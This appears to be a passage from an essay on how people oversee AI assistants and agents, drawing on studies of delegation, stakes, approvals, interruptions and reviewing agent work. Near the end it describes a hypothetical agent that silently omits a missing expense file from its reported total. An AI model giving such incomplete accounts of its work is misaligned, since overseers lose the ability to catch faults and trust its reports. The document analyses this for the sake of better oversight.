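A support company could run a more informative test during ordinary work. It could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its new staff. After three months, it could switch off suggestions in some of those workers' chats and compare those chats with the other half's. Recording whether each chat solved the customer's problem would fill the main gap in the outage evidence. Customers would notice little, since the assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gave no suggestions in about a third of chats.

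Consultancies would find this harder, because their projects are long and rarely have an agreed right answer. They could instead give staff an unfamiliar practice case to solve without AI, as they already do with job applicants.

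## Tasks handed to AI agents

The support workers and consultants saw what the AI had written before anyone else did, but an AI agent can act before the user has checked its work. If the bookkeeping manager gives an agent access to her mailbox and asks it to fill five interview slots, it may send the invitations before she has seen a name, and rejecting the list then means withdrawing five invitations. To keep control, besides reading the answer carefully, she has to choose which task to hand over, set limits (for example, the agent may draft emails but not send them), check what it did, and be able to stop it in time.

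Programming is the most common use of AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. Other firms use the API to build Claude into their own products. Other agents sent meeting reminders, watched inboxes for urgent messages or placed cryptocurrency trades, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

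People also delegate more of the same work when they use an agent. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic rated how much each conversation left to the AI's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic explained in the January edition that it gets such ratings by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, another agent that the report groups with chat. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code.

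### The stakes of 250,000 conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide work with Claude when they can still read every answer. It covers 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from late April and early May 2026, excluding Claude Code and Cowork. The researchers, all at Stanford University, wrote the rating instructions. Anthropic had AI models apply them to its logs, much as it did in the study of disempowerment in personal conversations, and gave the researchers only grouped results.

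Shao and colleagues first tested each set of instructions on ten public conversations. The model's ratings initially matched the human ratings 56% of the time, and the researchers reworded the instructions until all the ratings matched. Because they reused the same ten conversations, the final score of 100% is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on new ones.

The model rated the stakes of a task by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. The table excludes the 34% of conversations that involved no task with clear stakes.

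| Stakes | Example in the rating instructions | Share of tasks | Users mainly adapted the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Draft of a team presentation | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | Regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

Shao and colleagues stress that 56% of tasks were consequential or high-stakes. These tasks made up about 37% of all conversations, and the threshold for "consequential" is low. One of their examples is a school presentation on the Rohingya crisis, which qualifies because it has an audience, a sensitive subject and a grade. High-stakes tasks are a better measure of serious delegation. They made up about 8% of all conversations and were most common in legal and financial guidance, at about 24%.

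People put more work into tasks with higher stakes. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who seemed to accept the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But users adapted the output less often in high-stakes tasks than in consequential ones, while asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%.

In their results, Shao and colleagues take this last change to mean that users examine the output most closely when the stakes are highest. In their conclusion, they warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Both could be true, but of different people. Someone who asks what a contract clause means is examining the reasons for it, so the AI is assisting her even if she changes nothing. But if she knows no contract law, she can judge the clause only by the AI's explanation.

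### Who leads

Shao and colleagues rated human agency on a five-step scale, from the AI handling a task alone to complete human involvement. They placed 72% of conversations on the fourth step, "human leads, AI assists", and 18% on the two lowest steps. They conclude that users mostly direct the AI and keep ownership of the work.

The rating instructions do not support such a strong conclusion. Under them, the model had to choose the fourth step if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". This criterion measures whether the AI needs human input, not who makes the decisions. A patient who lists her symptoms and then follows whatever advice she gets has supplied the required input. Personal medical guidance was among the least "autonomous" uses, with only 4.9% of conversations on the two lowest steps.

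Within nearly every kind of task, conversations covered the whole scale of user involvement. The AI worked largely alone in 59% of conversations about creating presentation slides and 53% of those about converting documents, but people were more involved in the rest. Shao and colleagues infer that users decide in each conversation how much control to keep. However, their data do not follow individual users, so the variation could also come from people with different fixed habits, or from differences between tasks in the same category, such as slides for a class and slides for investors.

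### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index divides the same kind of conversation differently, into five types of interaction listed in the March 2026 report. Two count as automation: "directive" conversations, in which the user asks for a result ("translate this document"), and "feedback loops", in which the user asks for a result and then for changes ("edit this email", followed by "make it more casual"). The other three count as augmentation: working on something with Claude over several rounds, having Claude check one's work, and learning.

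Augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November, according to the trade publication PPC Land. That leaves a little under half for automation, far more than the 18% that Shao and colleagues placed on their two lowest steps a few months later. The gap probably reflects different definitions more than a change in behaviour. A user who asks for four rewrites of an email is automating under Anthropic's definition, but she supplies input each time, so Shao and colleagues' model could easily have classed her as leading.

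Neither measure separates assistance from delegation, because the categories describe the form of an exchange, while control depends on what the user does with the answer. The woman with the email may read each version closely and reject what she dislikes, while someone in an "augmented" conversation may ask for an explanation and accept it without thinking.

In a 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' API uses as automation, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. The API share had fallen sharply by February 2026, more likely because Claude Code had grown to a large part of API traffic than because people had taken back some of the work. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately.

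The March report also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users more often refined their work with Claude and less often just gave it instructions. Their conversations succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, after adjustment for task, model and country. They may have learned that staying involved gets better results. But people who got poor results may also have left, and early users may have been more skilled from the start.

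### Friction and learning

About half of the conversations in Shao and colleagues' study contained friction, which they define as anything that slows the user's progress, from a vague request to a wrong answer. In 42% of these cases, the user and Claude both contributed, typically because the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong. Claude alone caused the friction in 39%, mostly because it could not do what the user wanted, and the user alone caused it in 19%.

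Friction often helped in difficult work such as debugging software or developing a brand. Users actively dealt with it in 79% of cases, and some steps worked much better than others. The model rated the result as productive 82% of the time when users challenged the AI's reasoning and 77% of the time when they corrected a factual error. Both responses require the user to know enough to see that something is wrong. Errors that nobody notices usually cause no friction, so these figures only describe how people handle the problems they see.

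The study found that Claude taught the user something in 67% of the 175,000 conversations in which the user seemed to want to learn, or about 47% of all conversations (117,544 / 249,834). Only 15% of the teaching was in academic work, compared with 18% each in health and software. The rating is based on what Claude wrote, so it doesn't show whether users learned anything.

Claude taught about equally often across 19 countries, but what users did with the explanations varied. In countries that scored higher on an index of readiness for AI, users asked for understanding more often and used the output unchanged less often. With so few countries, the relationship between readiness and using the output unchanged only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

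For the June report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their conversations. 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who automated most of their sessions were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and that skills could still be eroding. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial overestimated their own learning, so users' impressions are poor evidence of whether they are keeping their skills.

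### What people want to hand over

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults, most of them familiar with AI, to imagine an agent that could do a task completely. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks from everyday life and work, and rated how much of each the AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel tasks averaged 2.40, and mental health and emotional support tasks averaged 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases.

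Survey respondents answered separate questions about how much of the task the AI should do, how much collaboration the task needed and how far the AI should take the lead. People who were more willing to let the AI lead also wanted it to do more. The need for collaboration was practically unrelated to desired automation. After adjustment for trust and other factors, each extra point on the five-point collaboration scale was associated with a 0.01-point increase in desired automation (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.05). Wheeler and colleagues conclude that collaboration and automation are not two ends of one scale.

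The conclusion is sensible, but the question does not quite test it. Respondents said how much collaboration a task would need to succeed, and they may think a task needs their involvement but wish it didn't. Their own descriptions are better evidence. In about a quarter of these, respondents asked the AI both to carry out the task and to help or work alongside them. One wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but get approval before confirming any.

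Wheeler and colleagues describe this as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which people delegate the work and keep the final decision. Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. Nobody had asked about approval, so many people who didn't mention it may have taken it for granted. Still, a designer who added an approval step only when users requested one would leave it out for most of them.

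### The person or the task

Stated preferences varied a good deal between tasks, but in an experiment with a working assistant, differences between people mattered more. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 undergraduates 16 short tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the usual menus and forms. A second could also ask an AI assistant to make the changes, and the researchers told a third to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

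Consistent differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent to the assistant. Some students hardly used it, even in the group told to rely on it. The kind of operation made no clear difference to how many they sent. Students averaged 0.39 messages per task that involved a deletion and 0.25 per task that involved an update, although deletions are harder to undo. Using the assistant reduced the number of clicks but did not measurably save time.

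Dizon and colleagues have good reasons to call the result on risk inconclusive. Message counts do not measure whether students worded a deletion more carefully or checked it afterwards. The posts and accounts existed only for the experiment, so a mistaken deletion would have harmed nobody. All the students also did the jobs in the same order, which mixes the effect of risk with the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers still recommend building previews, confirmation steps and an undo function into the assistant, since designers cannot rely on users to hold back when an action is destructive. That advice seems right even if risk has a larger effect than the experiment could detect.

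The experiment offers one explanation for why people on Claude.ai delegate the same kind of task to different degrees. Each person may have a steady habit of delegating more or less, rather than deciding case by case.

Some people deliberately limit what they ask AI to do. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people look for mistakes in database queries, with ChatGPT available for most of the tasks. Nearly three-quarters of their requests asked for an explanation or for help with a limited step, although the models could often have repaired the whole query. Some participants withheld information, such as the full task description, so that the AI could act only as a teaching assistant or a sounding board. Withholding information is an unusually secure limit because it does not depend on the AI following an instruction, but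 it is much harder to do with an agent that can open the files itself. The participants were probably more careful than most users, because they came from the researchers' professional networks and a mailing list for database specialists, and they worked with an observer beside them.

### How often people step in

Claude Code's standard settings require the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

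Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it may be a better form of control for long tasks, since someone who has clicked "approve" two hundred times is unlikely to read the next request. But users who approve each step can refuse one instead of interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions comes from the change in settings rather than from closer attention.

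The more serious gap is that nobody knows which turns users should have interrupted. Users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, but nobody has counted the mistakes that users let through. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of agents' requests, a figure with the same problem. Like any overall override rate, it could result from users refusing exactly the bad requests or from users refusing at random.

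Human involvement was also less common in complex work. On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. This is partly because approving each of several hundred steps would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so most mistakes could be corrected if someone noticed them. Anthropic's figures may miss some human checks, because it could not see those its customers made outside the system.

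In Claude Code, the agent often determined when the user had a say. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses help users who would otherwise have to watch the whole time, but they protect users only if they come at the right moments. Anthropic did not measure whether they did.

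### Is reviewing a form of control?

Anthropic has built its own work around agents, so its staff have a lot to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company began producing more code per person as agents spread, and that by August agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead build tools that show what the agents are doing. Anthropic sells these agents and has reason to present the change as a success, but admitting that its staff cannot read everything goes against that interest.

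A user who reviews an agent's work still sets the goal and can reject the result, but may be unable to judge it. Reading is quicker than writing partly because it demands less thought, and students who let an agent write their web page understood the code less well than those who had only a chatbot's help. A user who relies on the agent's own summary may also miss anything it omits.

An agent adding up a year's expenses might be unable to find the file for March. If it reports a total without mentioning the missing file, the total may look reasonable, and a careful reader could check every sum and find nothing wrong.

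A simple calculation shows how much a manager's ability to catch faults depends on what AI agents report. Suppose she hands over 100 tasks a week, and obstacles spoil five of them. If the agents report three of the obstacles, she checks those three tasks and a random 20% of the rest. She then catches 3.4 of the five faults on average (3 + 0.2 × 2). If the agents report only one obstacle, the same approach catches 1.8 (1 + 0.2 × 4), and she would have to inspect 60% of the unflagged tasks to get back to 3.4. If reading all 100 tasks takes 20 hours, her weekly reading time would rise from about 4 hours to about 12, assuming that an inspection always reveals the fault.

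Better reporting therefore helps her more than extra diligence. She can tell the agent to list whatever blocked its work, and she can also ask for evidence that does not depend on the agent's account. One respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' study wanted an agent that cancelled a subscription to "show [them] proof that it did". For the shortlist, an automatic log of the files the agent opened would show at once if it had read only 31 of the forty applications, but not whether it had judged them well.

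Reviewers need to know the work to catch an agent's mistakes, and companies may be hiring fewer of the people who would learn it. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants. Today's reviewers mostly learned to program by writing code themselves, and a company could test whether that experience matters by planting faults in agents' work and comparing how many its older and newer reviewers catch.
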